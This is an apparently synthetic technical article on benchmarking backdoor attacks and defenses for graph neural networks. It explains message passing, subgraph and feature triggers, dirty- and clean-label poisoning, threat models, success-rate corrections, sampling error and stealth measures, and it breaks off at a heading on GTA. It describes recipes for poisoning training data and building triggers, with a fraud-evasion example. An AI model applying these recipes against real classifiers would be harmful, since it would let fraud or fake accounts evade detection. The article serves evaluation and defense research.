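# Benchmarking backdoor attacks and defenses on graph neural networks

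## How a graph neural network can carry a backdoor

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that connect them. People use GNNs where the links between things matter as much as the things themselves, as with friendships on a social network, payments between accounts or bonds between atoms. A backdoor attack interferes with training so that the finished model predicts the attacker's chosen class when an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker also chose, but behaves normally on ordinary inputs. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) presents what it describes as the first such attack on GNNs. Its motivating example is fraud, where the owner of a fake social-media account wants a detector to classify the account as genuine. Researchers have since published many more attacks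 and a smaller number of defenses. Comparing them fairly requires knowing how a GNN computes its predictions and what attackers and defenders are each allowed to see and change.

### Message passing

Each node of a graph has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses a version of Cora, a standard test graph, with 2,708 documents as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each document's vector has 1,433 entries that record the words in it, and the task is to sort the documents into seven classes. The matrix $X$ holds one feature vector per row, and the adjacency matrix $A$ has an entry $A_{ij}$ that is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise.

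A GNN layer replaces each node's vector with a mixture of its own vector and its neighbors' vectors. This step is message passing. In Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), the update for all nodes at once is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X,$$

which for a single node $v$ comes to

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v\,\tilde{d}_u}}\; h_u^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right).$$

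Here $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from every node to itself, so that each node keeps some of its own information. $\tilde{d}_v$ is the number of edges at $v$, including the added one, and $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of these counts. $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbors, $W^{(l)}$ holds the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The fraction in the sum is the degree normalization. It keeps a node with a thousand neighbors from ending up with far larger numbers than a node with two, and it shrinks the messages from neighbors that have many edges.

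Attackers rely on how far information travels between nodes. One layer brings in information from a node's direct neighbors, and $K$ layers bring in information from nodes up to $K$ edges away.

### One node or one whole graph

In node classification, the data are usually one large graph, and the network predicts a label for each node. Each input is a node plus the part of its surroundings that the layers can reach. Labels tend to be scarce. For example, Kipf and Welling trained on Cora with only 20 labeled documents per class, though they also used the feature vectors of all the other documents.

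In graph classification, the data are separate graphs, each with one label. After the last layer, the network merges all of a graph's node vectors into one, such as by averaging them, and classifies the result. For example, the Twitter dataset of Zhang and colleagues has 1,481 graphs, each made of one account, its followers and followees, and the links among them, and each labeled "fake" or "genuine".

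When an attacker poisons training data made up of separate graphs, a trigger in one graph leaves the others unchanged, but in one large graph, nodes share neighbors, so a trigger beside one node can leak into the representations of others. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) describes a node-level version of the attack GTA that deliberately exploits this leak, aiming to push every node within $K$ edges of the trigger into the target class, the label that the attacker wants.

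### What one extra neighbor does

Take a node $v$ with features $(1.0,\ 0.0)$ and two neighbors, $a = (0.8,\ 0.2)$ and $b = (0.9,\ 0.1)$. To keep the arithmetic easy, let the layer take a plain average over $v$ and its neighbors, with no trained weights. The new representation of $v$ is

$$\frac{(1.0,\,0.0) + (0.8,\,0.2) + (0.9,\,0.1)}{3} = (0.90,\ 0.10).$$

Now attach a third neighbor $t$ with the extreme features $(0,\ 10)$. The average runs over four vectors and becomes

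$$\frac{(2.7,\ 0.3) + (0,\ 10)}{4} \approx (0.68,\ 2.58).$$

The features of $v$, $a$ and $b$ have not changed. If the classifier picks class A when the first number is larger and class B when the second is, its prediction for $v$ flips from A to B. The prediction also flips with the GCN's weighting, though the numbers differ. If $a$, $b$ and $t$ have no edges except the one to $v$, the representation goes from about $(1.03,\ 0.12)$ to about $(0.85,\ 3.64)$.

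Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, give the general form of this shift for a simplified GNN that aggregates over $l$ layers without trained weights or nonlinear steps in between:

$$\Delta h_v = \sum_u \left(\pi'_{vu} - \pi_{vu}\right) x_u + \sum_u \pi'_{vu}\, \Delta x_u .$$

Here $\pi_{vu}$ is the weight of node $u$'s features at node $v$ in the clean graph, $\pi'_{vu}$ is the same weight after the attack, and $\Delta x_u$ is the change to $u$'s features. New edges act through the first sum and edited features through the second. In the example, only the first sum contributes. The weight of $t$ rises from 0 to 1/4, while the weights of $v$, $a$ and $b$ fall from 1/3 to 1/4.

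The shift also has to point in the right direction. Pan and colleagues show that a small shift $\Delta h_v$ can lower the loss for the target class only if $\langle w_{y_t} - \bar{w}_v,\ \Delta h_v\rangle > 0$, where $w_{y_t}$ is the classifier's weight vector for the target class and $\bar{w}_v$ is the average of all the class weight vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each class. In the example, the second feature happened to favor class B. A backdoor attacker instead uses the training data to create the connection between the shift and the target class.

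### Planting the rule through training data

Yang, Li and Li describe the usual recipe. The attacker picks a small share of the training examples, the victims, places the trigger in each of them and gives them the target label. Someone then trains a GNN on the mixture of poisoned and clean examples. Later the attacker puts the trigger into a test input, and the model returns the target class. Formally, the training run minimizes

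$$\sum_{u\ \text{clean}} \ell\big(f(u),\, y_u\big) \;+\; \sum_{v\ \text{victim}} \ell\big(f(v\ \text{with trigger}),\, y_t\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $y_u$ the correct label of a clean example and $y_t$ the target label. Whoever trains the model minimizes the whole sum without knowing that the second part exists.

The network learns the rule because the victims have little else in common. Suppose ten victims on Cora come from several classes and all carry one false label. Their words and citations do not predict that label, but the trigger does, so the network can lower its loss by associating the trigger with the label. The clean examples preserve its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore preferred triggers that are rare among clean graphs, so that clean examples would not weaken the association.

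A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker installs in a model beforehand and can then reuse. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a test input altered to fool a model as it stands. This kind of attacker needs a new alteration for each input and does worse without knowing the model.

### Subgraph triggers and feature triggers

A subgraph trigger consists of nodes and edges, and in graph classification the attacker can write it over part of the existing graph. Zhang and colleagues pick $t$ nodes at random, match them to the trigger's $t$ nodes and replace the connections among them with the trigger's. For example, a trigger with four nodes and four edges connects four of the six possible pairs and leaves the other two unconnected, whatever was there before. The chosen nodes keep their links to the rest of the graph.

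In node classification the attacker more often attaches new nodes to the victim. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines DPGBA, an attack whose trigger nodes resemble clean nodes statistically. With triggers of three nodes, DPGBA learned to connect the victim to the trigger by a single edge on Cora, but by three edges, one to each trigger node, on OGB-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 nodes. Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that any trigger must have enough influence to outweigh the victim's other neighbors, either through many trigger nodes or a few very strong ones. The small example shows both options. Three new neighbors with the milder features $(0,\ 2)$ move $v$ to $(0.45,\ 1.05)$, which flips the prediction as the single extreme neighbor did, though by a smaller margin.

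A feature trigger changes the feature values of existing nodes but no edges. On Cora, an attacker could set the same ten of the 1,433 word entries to 1 in every victim document. In the small example, raising $v$'s own second feature from 0 to 10 gives an average of $(0.90,\ 3.43)$, and the whole shift comes from the second sum in Pan and colleagues' formula. Published attacks work under tighter limits. *SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) caps the number of feature dimensions it may change and rules some out altogether, because in a financial network, for example, edits to credit records would probably set off alarms.

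Images usually share one size and pixel grid, so an attacker can put a sticker in the same corner of each, but graphs vary in size and have no corners. Edges are also either present or absent, so an attacker can't change one faintly, as they could a pixel's color. Defenses adapted from images often do poorly on graphs.

### What the attacker and the defender know

Most work on node classification assumes that the attacker can see the whole training graph, including its features, edges and labels, but doesn't know the architecture or parameters of the model that will be trained on it. The attacker therefore trains a substitute, called a surrogate model, and designs triggers that work on it, hoping they will also work on the target model. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) makes similar assumptions, and its attacker tunes triggers on the surrogate, then publishes the poisoned dataset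 for others to train on. At test time, the attacker can attach triggers to the nodes they want the model to misclassify, as *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) specifies.

Other attacks require less access, or more. The random-subgraph attack of Zhang and colleagues needs no surrogate. The attacker only has to contribute some training graphs and their labels, which malicious users may be able to do when a dataset comes from the public. The attacker in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) starts from a trained GNN and alters its parameters. Both that paper and Ding and colleagues call their setting "gray-box", although their attackers have different access. Yang, Li and Li's survey uses the same word for partial access to the model, which may include its architecture. A comparison therefore has to state what each attacker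 sees, because the label is not specific enough. Access to the whole training graph is a strong assumption for a single dishonest user, but a more natural one for whoever compiles the dataset.

The defender in this literature usually trains the model. In the setting of Yang, Tang and colleagues, the defender has the poisoned training graph but does not know which nodes are victims, which are trigger nodes or which class is the target. In Pan and colleagues' setting, the defender also does not know the type of attack, and so cannot assume that a trigger has edges of its own. The defender must produce a classifier that is accurate on clean nodes and resists triggers in a graph it did not see in training. The defender has no clean copy of the data for comparison, so the only evidence of poisoning is whatever traces the trigger leaves in the features, the edges or the behavior of a trained model.

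### Dirty labels and clean labels

The recipe above is a dirty-label attack because it gives victims a false label. In node classification, the attacker doesn't have to overwrite existing labels. Ding and colleagues choose victims among unlabeled training nodes and assign them the target label.

A clean-label attack modifies nodes that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. In *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024) find the target-class node with the most neighbors and copy its largest feature values into the same positions in other target-class nodes. At test time, they write those values into nodes they want the model to assign to the target class.

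A backdoor is harder to plant when the attacker cannot change training labels. The poisoned nodes' own features already predict their labels, so the network can fit them without relying on the trigger. *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds the same obstacle with whole graphs, where the ordinary structure of target-class graphs outweighs the trigger. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) reports that existing graph backdoors generally fail when the attacker cannot change labels.

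Some published figures are much higher than that. Xing and colleagues report average attack success rates (the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class) between 87.8% and 98.9% with a poisoning rate of 0.04. Xia et al. (2025), in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, report 100% against GraphSAGE, another GNN design, while reducing ordinary accuracy by at most 0.5%. Part of the gap probably comes from what each group tested. An attack that relies on false labels should work less well without them, while Xing's and Xia's groups built their attacks for clean labels and ran the tests themselves.

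For graphs, the attacker's lack of access to labels is a better argument for clean-label attacks than stealth, the usual one. Xing and colleagues argue that a false label gives the attack away because it contradicts the content of the example. That holds for a picture of a dog labeled "cat", but it is less convincing for graphs because, as Yang, Tang and colleagues point out, a person can seldom tell a node's true label from its features and edges. A user who can edit their own profile, however, usually cannot edit the label that a moderator assigns to it, and Zhang, Ma and Dai call relabeling impractical for this kind of reason. A table of dirty-label and clean-label success rates therefore compares attackers with different powers, and the one who may relabel has the easier job.

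## Choosing the datasets, splits and success measures

Comparing backdoor attacks requires a fixed set of graphs, a fixed split into training and test data, and a fixed definition of success. As of October 2026, there doesn't seem to be a standard suite that provides these for the most common setting, in which one party trains a GNN on one dataset. Several projects are close to this, and some of their results are useful for deciding how to set up a comparison.

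### The nearest existing suites

Software libraries for attacking GNNs mostly leave out backdoors. *Framework GNN-AID* (Lukyanov, Drobyshevskiy and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Python library with seven defenses and seven attacks, none of which is a backdoor. The attacks include random edge deletion and Nettack, which alters edges and features to make a model misclassify one chosen node. The library can poison data before training and alter inputs after training, but it treats these as independent steps. A backdoor attack has to use the same trigger in both, so a user would need to write code to connect them. Another library, *GraphWar*, lists two backdoor attacks, both from one 2022 paper.

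Lukyanov and colleagues also found that on Cora, a defense that deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features lowered accuracy from 90% to 82% when there was no attack. Under an attack that altered inputs after training, a different defense raised accuracy from 57% to 78%, but adding the edge-deleting defense lowered it to 69%. A benchmark should therefore also run every defense on unpoisoned data, and shouldn't assume that two defenses work better than one.

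The largest suite devoted to backdoors covers federated learning, in which several parties, called clients, train on private data and a server merges their weights into one model. Liu, Lai and colleagues, in *Bkd-FedGNN* (2025), used 13 datasets, seven for node classification and six for graph classification, and three GNN designs: GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbor. They ran 1,725 configurations five times each, for over 8,000 tests. They count 13 factors, though their table of settings lists eight, and they vary one factor while holding the others at default values. By default, one of five clients is malicious. Their results for the trigger itself differ sharply between the two tasks:

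| Change | Node classification | Graph classification |
|---|---|---|
| Larger trigger | ASR rises for GCN, falls for GAT and GraphSAGE | ASR rises for all three |
| Trigger tailored to each input instead of one generic trigger | Higher ASR on most models | Lower ASR |
| Trigger at high-degree or highly clustered nodes instead of random ones | Much higher ASR | Higher for GCN, lower for GAT and GraphSAGE |

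The same paper's list of takeaways is less reliable than its detailed results, so the detailed results are the better ones to use. For example, according to the list, a higher poisoning rate raises ASR, but in the detailed results for node classification, ASR falls slightly as the poisoning rate rises.

Liu and colleagues divide an attack into generating a trigger and injecting it, and this division works equally well outside federated learning. Their numbers are harder to apply there, because in their setup the server mixes the malicious client's weights with those of four honest ones. They also measure ASR separately on malicious and normal clients, a distinction that doesn't exist when one party trains the model. Most of the defenses they tried are rules for merging clients' weights, which have no equivalent in ordinary training.

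*BadGCL* (2026) compares eight existing graph backdoor attacks, including GTA and SPEAR, under one threat model in continual learning, where a model learns a sequence of tasks. The attacker can poison only the first task. An attack may rank low because later training erased its backdoor, even if the backdoor was strong at first, so the ranking may not hold for a model that is trained only once.

### What equal settings changed for adversarial attacks

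*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) carefully re-evaluates adversarial attacks, which plant no reusable trigger. It runs seven attacks and eight defenses on six graphs under one procedure, in more than 453,000 experiments. It doesn't test backdoors, but a backdoor benchmark also has to choose the settings that this study equalized.

Evaluations differ in which nodes they attack. Many earlier papers attacked 40 nodes, made up of the ten that the model classified most confidently, the ten it barely got right and 20 random ones. Ngo and colleagues used 50, including the ten with the most edges and the ten with the fewest. High-degree nodes were hard to attack, with misclassification rates of only 0.05 to 0.28 even without any defense, so the older selection had made the attacks look stronger than they were.

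The same thing could easily happen with backdoors. Take again the node $v$ with features $(1.0,\ 0.0)$ in a network that averages a node with its neighbors. One extreme neighbor $(0,\ 10)$ flipped its prediction when it had two ordinary neighbors. If it has 20 ordinary neighbors with average features $(0.85,\ 0.15)$, the result is

$$\frac{(1.0,\ 0.0) + 20 \cdot (0.85,\ 0.15) + (0,\ 10)}{22} \approx (0.82,\ 0.59),$$

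and the prediction stays where it was. An average ASR depends on how many such nodes are in the test set, so a benchmark should also report ASR for low-degree and high-degree nodes separately.

The attacked model's settings mattered as well. Earlier studies often attacked a GNN with fixed settings, whereas Ngo and colleagues first tuned each model on validation data, as someone deploying it would. On Cora and Citeseer, another citation graph, the tuned models were generally easier to attack. Tuning changed one attack's misclassification rate on GIN, a GNN design, by 15.27% on average. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made the model harder to attack. Ngo and colleagues tuned on clean data, but a defender in the backdoor setting has only the poisoned graph. A backdoor benchmark should therefore adapt their procedure by tuning for validation accuracy on the poisoned graph, and never for ASR, which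 the defender can't measure.

Ngo and colleagues also added a deliberately simple attack that picks which edges to change from node degrees and features, with no surrogate model or gradients. It ranked last of the seven attacks on average against undefended models on homophilous graphs, where connected nodes tend to be alike. But against defended models on the same graphs, it had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 settings for attacks after training and in 18 of 45 for poisoning. The random-subgraph attack of Zhang and colleagues can serve as a similar baseline in a backdoor benchmark, to test whether learning a trigger improves on a random one against a given defense.

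### The node-classification protocol

Recent papers on node classification largely follow the same procedure, which Pan and Chen describe in detail. They randomly split the nodes, 80% into a training graph and 20% into an unseen graph. The attacker poisons only the training graph, and a GNN then trains on it. Pan and Chen add triggers to half of the unseen nodes to measure ASR and leave the other half clean to measure accuracy. Researchers call this split inductive because the model doesn't see the test nodes during training. Ngo and colleagues instead use a transductive split, where the test nodes and their edges are part of the graph during training and only their labels are hidden.

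| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Victims | Triggered test nodes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 40 | 271 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 160 | 1,972 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 7 | 160 | 8,925 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 565 | 16,934 |

The last column gives a tenth of each graph's nodes. The victims make up about 1.8% of the training nodes on Cora but only 0.2% on Flickr, so a difference in ASR between those two graphs may reflect the poisoning budget as much as the graphs themselves.

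Even the name "Cora" does not fully specify a dataset. Kipf and Welling give 1,433 word features per document, Pan and Chen give 1,443, and Ngo and colleagues give 1,432. Ngo and colleagues also count 5,069 edges instead of 5,429. Some of these differences are probably typing errors, and some may come from cleaning the data differently. A benchmark should report the counts of the files it actually loads.

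A benchmark should also specify how it handles edges between the training graph and the unseen part. If each node has a 20% chance of landing in the unseen part, only about 4% of edges have both ends there ($0.2 \times 0.2$). Dropping the edges between the parts would therefore reduce the average Cora test node's neighbors from about four to 0.8. A trigger would then have almost no original neighbors to outweigh, so every attack could well look strong. Keeping the test nodes' edges to the training graph gives a more realistic test.

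Triggers attached to one half of the unseen nodes can also affect predictions on the other half, so it's safer to measure clean accuracy on a copy of the graph without triggers. Attaching triggers to one test node at a time, or to small batches of nodes that lie far apart, also keeps them from strengthening one another's effect, though this takes longer on OGB-arxiv.

Cora and Pubmed are both homophilous, and attacks may rank differently on graphs that aren't. In Ngo and colleagues' experiments, Nettack had an average rank of 1.64 among the seven attacks on homophilous graphs and 5.48 on Squirrel and Chameleon, two graphs where connected nodes often have different labels. GNNGuard, a defense that weakens edges between dissimilar nodes, removed every edge of Chameleon, so no edge-changing attack could succeed and GNNGuard had a perfect score. Adding at least one such graph to the usual four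 would show whether a backdoor defense also scores well by removing the edges.

### The graph-classification protocol

The protocol for graph classification is less settled. Zhang and colleagues trained on two thirds of each dataset and tested on the rest. Their datasets were 658 Bitcoin transactions labeled licit or illicit, the 1,481 Twitter accounts, and COLLAB, which contains 5,000 collaboration networks of researchers in three fields of physics. By default, they poisoned 5% of the training graphs and targeted class 1, which means "licit" on Bitcoin and "genuine" on Twitter. More recently, *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) tested a defense against three subgraph-trigger attacks, using four datasets and four GNN designs.

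Most of the details that matter in node classification matter less in graph classification, since a trigger in one graph can't leak into another, but node features still need attention. Zhang and colleagues used each node's degree as its only feature, so when their trigger rewires some of a graph's nodes, it also changes those nodes' features. On a dataset whose features don't depend on the edges, such as atom types in molecules, the same trigger would change only the edges, so results from the two kinds of dataset shouldn't be averaged together.

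Their split also has no validation set. Anyone tuning models for a benchmark should hold one out from the training graphs, because tuning on the test graphs would inflate the results.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Let $f$ be the trained model, $y_x$ the correct label of input $x$, $y_t$ the target class and $\tau(x)$ the input after the attacker has added the trigger. For a set $C$ of clean test inputs,

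$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) = y_x\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For ASR, let $T$ be the test inputs that are to receive a trigger and whose correct label is not already the target class. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tau(x)) = y_t\big], \qquad y_x \neq y_t \ \text{for all } x \in T.$$

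Leaving out target-class inputs changes the ASR a lot when there are few classes. Suppose a third of Pubmed's test nodes belong to the target class and a model with 85% accuracy ignores the trigger. If those nodes counted, the attack would have an ASR of about 28% ($0.85 / 3$) without changing any predictions. Pan and Chen report an ASR of 0.00% on Pubmed for their defense against DPGBA, with a clean accuracy of 85.47%. That's hardly possible unless they excluded target-class nodes.

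Zhang and colleagues say they exclude target-class graphs when computing the attack success rate, but their printed formula divides by the number of all clean test graphs instead of the number of triggered ones. Their Bitcoin test set has 220 graphs, of which 110 are outside the target class, so the printed formula cannot give more than 0.50. They report 0.78, so they must have divided by 110, as their text describes.

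Clean accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of the same GNN trained on unpoisoned data. On the Twitter dataset, Zhang and colleagues' clean model got 0.71 and their backdoored model 0.69, so the backdoor lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The difference is more informative than the 0.69 alone, which a reader used to other datasets might take as a sign of a damaged model.

On Flickr, Pan and Chen's undefended GCNs had clean accuracies between 43.61% and 45.44%. A model that always predicts the most common class may not score much worse, and its ASR would be exactly zero if that class isn't the target. Reporting accuracy for each class separately would show whether a defense had lowered ASR by making the model predict a single class.

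### Correcting for what a clean model already does

A model can assign triggered inputs to the target class for reasons that have nothing to do with a backdoor. It may simply make mistakes, or the trigger may damage the graph so badly that the model starts guessing. Zhang and colleagues measured both effects with a model trained on clean data, which makes their results a good example:

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
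|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, triggered graphs (ASR) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Clean model, clean graphs | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Clean model, triggered graphs | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

All the rates are for test graphs outside the target class, so on Bitcoin the clean model puts 40% of the illicit transactions in the "licit" class before any attack.

If a share $b$ of the inputs would go to the target class anyway, and the attack moves a share $s$ of the others, then $\text{ASR} = b + (1-b)\,s$. Solving for $s$ gives the corrected rate

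$$s = \frac{\text{ASR} - b}{1 - b}.$$

Teachers use the same correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. With the clean model on clean graphs as the baseline, the results are

$$\text{Bitcoin: } \frac{0.78-0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.63, \qquad \text{Twitter: } \frac{0.82-0.19}{0.81} \approx 0.78, \qquad \text{COLLAB: } \frac{0.75-0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.67.$$

With the clean model on triggered graphs as the baseline, they are

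$$\text{Bitcoin: } \frac{0.78-0.51}{0.49} \approx 0.55, \qquad \text{Twitter: } \frac{0.82-0.24}{0.76} \approx 0.76, \qquad \text{COLLAB: } \frac{0.75-0.52}{0.48} \approx 0.48.$$

The attack looks strongest on Twitter with either baseline. It looks stronger on COLLAB than on Bitcoin if the baseline is how often a clean model predicts the target class on clean graphs, but weaker if the baseline is how often it does so on triggered graphs. The order changes because COLLAB's clean model assigns 25% of clean graphs to the target class but 52% of triggered ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that the target class, class 1, has the most training graphs on COLLAB, so a model that can't classify a graph reliably tends to predict it.

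The first baseline measures what the attacker gains over doing nothing, which is what a fraud investigator would care about. The second isolates the effect of poisoning the training data. It is better for comparing backdoor attacks, because a trigger that fools a clean model just as often isn't using a backdoor. The second baseline should matter most for attacks such as GTA, which optimize their triggers and might find ones that work on any model. On a graph with many classes, such as OGB-arxiv, which has 40, the first baseline will usually be small, but the second may not be.

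The formula assumes that every input the clean model puts in the target class stays there after the attack. A benchmark that stores individual predictions can avoid this assumption by counting the inputs that only the backdoored model puts in the target class. Ngo and colleagues go further and attack only nodes that the model already classified correctly. This removes the first baseline, but two models may then be tested on different nodes.

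### Sampling error and repeated runs

Zhang and colleagues' ASR of 0.78 on Bitcoin comes from 110 test graphs. If a test set of $n$ independent graphs gives a rate $p$, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{110}} \approx 0.04.$$

The true Bitcoin rate could therefore plausibly lie between about 0.70 and 0.86. COLLAB has 866 test graphs outside the target class, which gives a standard error of about 0.015. The three-point gap between 0.78 and 0.75 is smaller than its own standard error of about 0.04, so it isn't clear which of the two datasets has the higher rate, even before correction. Correcting for a baseline increases the uncertainty, because the baseline is also an estimate and the formula divides by $1 - b$. For the second baseline, the corrected Bitcoin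 figure of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.09 if the two rates are treated as independent.

Separating a true 0.78 from a true 0.75 by two standard errors would take about 1,600 test graphs per dataset, more than twice as many as the whole Bitcoin dataset contains. Rotating the test set is an easier improvement. If each third of the data serves as the test set once, all 329 illicit Bitcoin transactions receive a trigger, and the standard error falls to about 0.023.

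If a defense stops the attack on all 271 triggered Cora nodes, the true ASR could still be about 1%. Clean accuracy on Cora has a standard error of more than two points in a single run. Under GTA, Pan and Chen's defense reaches 83.48% and the undefended GCN 82.74%, a gap of two nodes out of 271. They average over five runs, which helps, but the gap is weak evidence for their view that the defense improves accuracy. The standard error formula probably understates the error here, because nodes in one graph share neighbors and aren't independent. But comparing two models on the same test nodes is more precise than comparing them on different ones, since they'll get many of the same nodes wrong.

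Training adds randomness of its own through the split, the model's starting weights and the choice of victims. Pan and Chen and Liu and colleagues repeat each experiment five times. Ngo and colleagues use five splits with three runs on each, which lets them separate the two kinds of variation:

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{split}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{K R},$$

where $K$ is the number of splits, $R$ the number of runs per split, and the two $\sigma^2$ are the variances between splits and between runs. Extra runs on the same split shrink only the second term. Five new seeds on one fixed set of 110 graphs would leave the four-point sampling error exactly where it was.

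An average can be misleading without its spread. On Chameleon, the simple attack in Ngo and colleagues' study had a mean misclassification rate of 21.87% against an undefended GCN, with a standard deviation of 28.89 points, so it must have had almost no effect in some runs and a large effect in others. Each repetition of a backdoor experiment should redraw the split and the victims, and retrain both the attacker's trigger generator and the final model. The results should include the standard deviation.

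### Measuring stealth

Papers on graph backdoors often call an attack stealthy without specifying who would fail to notice it. A small loss of clean accuracy hides the attack from someone who only checks the finished model, but it doesn't show whether the poisoned graph looks unusual.

An obvious way to measure how much a subgraph trigger changes the graph it overwrites is to count the edges added or deleted. A trigger of $t$ nodes can change at most $t(t-1)/2$ edges. Zhang and colleagues' default trigger covers about 20% of an average graph's nodes. On Twitter, that is 13 nodes and at most 78 changed node pairs out of roughly 1,960, or 4%. The same attack can therefore seem large or small depending on whether one counts nodes or pairs. Counting edges also misses changes in a graph's overall shape, since one new edge can join two parts that had no connection. Comparing the eigenvalues of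 the normalized Laplacian matrices before and after the trigger is inserted captures more of these changes, because these matrices encode how a graph is connected.

In node classification, Pan and Chen's feature-based homophily is a useful measure. It is the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbors:

$$H(v) = \text{sim}\Big(x_v,\ \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\Big),$$

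where they use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For the node $v$ with its two ordinary neighbors, averaging gives $H(v) \approx 0.98$. The extreme neighbor $(0,\ 10)$ lowers it to 0.16, and three milder ones with features $(0,\ 2)$ lower it to 0.26.

On OGB-arxiv, clean nodes average 0.83. The trigger nodes of UGBA, an attack that makes triggers resemble their victims, average 0.80, while those of GTA average −0.10 and those of DPGBA 0.09. DPGBA's average is low even though the attack is designed to produce trigger nodes that look statistically normal, because a node can have ordinary features and still not fit its neighbors. A benchmark therefore needs at least one measure of whether trigger nodes look statistically normal and at least one of whether they fit their neighbors.

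The gap between victims and clean nodes also depends on the graph. Under SPEAR, which has no trigger nodes, victims average 0.09 on OGB-arxiv against 0.81 for clean nodes, but on Flickr they average 0.310 against 0.320. Because a detector works on individual nodes, the full distributions would be more useful than these averages.

Another way to measure stealth is to count how many poisoned nodes a detector finds. Pan and Chen report that their detector finds all of SPEAR's victims on OGB-arxiv. By default, it flags the 3% of nodes that look most suspicious, which is about 4,060 nodes on this dataset. At most 565 of them can be victims, so at least six out of seven flagged nodes are clean. Papers should always report recall, the share of poisoned nodes that a detector finds, together with precision, the share of flagged nodes that are poisoned.

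## How to run subgraph-trigger attacks

Most comparisons on node classification include the same four subgraph-trigger attacks. SBA uses a randomly drawn subgraph, while GTA, UGBA and DPGBA each train a neural network, the trigger generator, to produce a different trigger for each input. SBA and GTA were originally designed for other settings, so node-classification tables report adapted versions of them.

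### SBA: a random subgraph

SBA is the name that later papers give to the random-subgraph attack of Zhang and colleagues. It has no objective function, because the attacker doesn't optimize anything. They choose a trigger size $t$, a density $\rho$, the share of training graphs to poison and a random-graph model that draws the subgraph. The density is the share of node pairs that an edge connects,

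$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)},$$

where $e$ is the number of edges. The default density is 0.8, and the default size, 20% of the average graph, gives 3 nodes on Bitcoin, 13 on Twitter and 15 on COLLAB.

Zhang and colleagues tried three random-graph models:

- The Erdős–Rényi model connects each pair of nodes with probability $\rho$, independently of the other pairs. If the subgraph has no edges, the attacker draws again.
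- The small-world model arranges the nodes in a ring and connects each one to its $k = \lceil (t-1)\rho \rceil$ nearest neighbors. It then moves one end of each edge to a random node with probability 0.8.
- The preferential-attachment model starts with $k$ unconnected nodes and adds the rest one at a time. Each new node connects to $k$ existing ones and is more likely to pick those that already have many edges.

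Preferential attachment gives a $t$-node trigger $k(t-k)$ edges, which is at most $t^2/4$, so a 13-node trigger can't be denser than about 0.54. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the models at a density of 0.4, and the Erdős–Rényi triggers had the highest ASR. They suspect that the other two models produce subgraphs too similar to parts of clean graphs. The number of edges doesn't explain the result, because denser triggers worked better in their other tests and the preferential-attachment trigger on Twitter has more edges than the Erdős–Rényi one. It has 36 after rounding $k$ up, against an expected 31.

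A trigger should be rare among clean graphs, but small random subgraphs are often common. About half of random subgraphs with three nodes and a density of 0.8 are triangles, and most of the others are simple paths. Both shapes probably occur in many clean transaction graphs, which may partly explain why the corrected success rate was lower on Bitcoin (0.55) than on Twitter (0.76).

On the Twitter dataset, the attack worked nearly as well when Zhang and colleagues drew a new subgraph for every poisoned and every test graph (ASR 0.81) as when they used one fixed subgraph (0.82). The model had apparently learned to recognize a type of structure, a dense patch of 13 nodes, rather than one exact pattern. A benchmark should record which variant it runs, because a defense that searches for one repeated subgraph could catch the fixed version and miss the varying one.

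### GTA: a trigger for each graph

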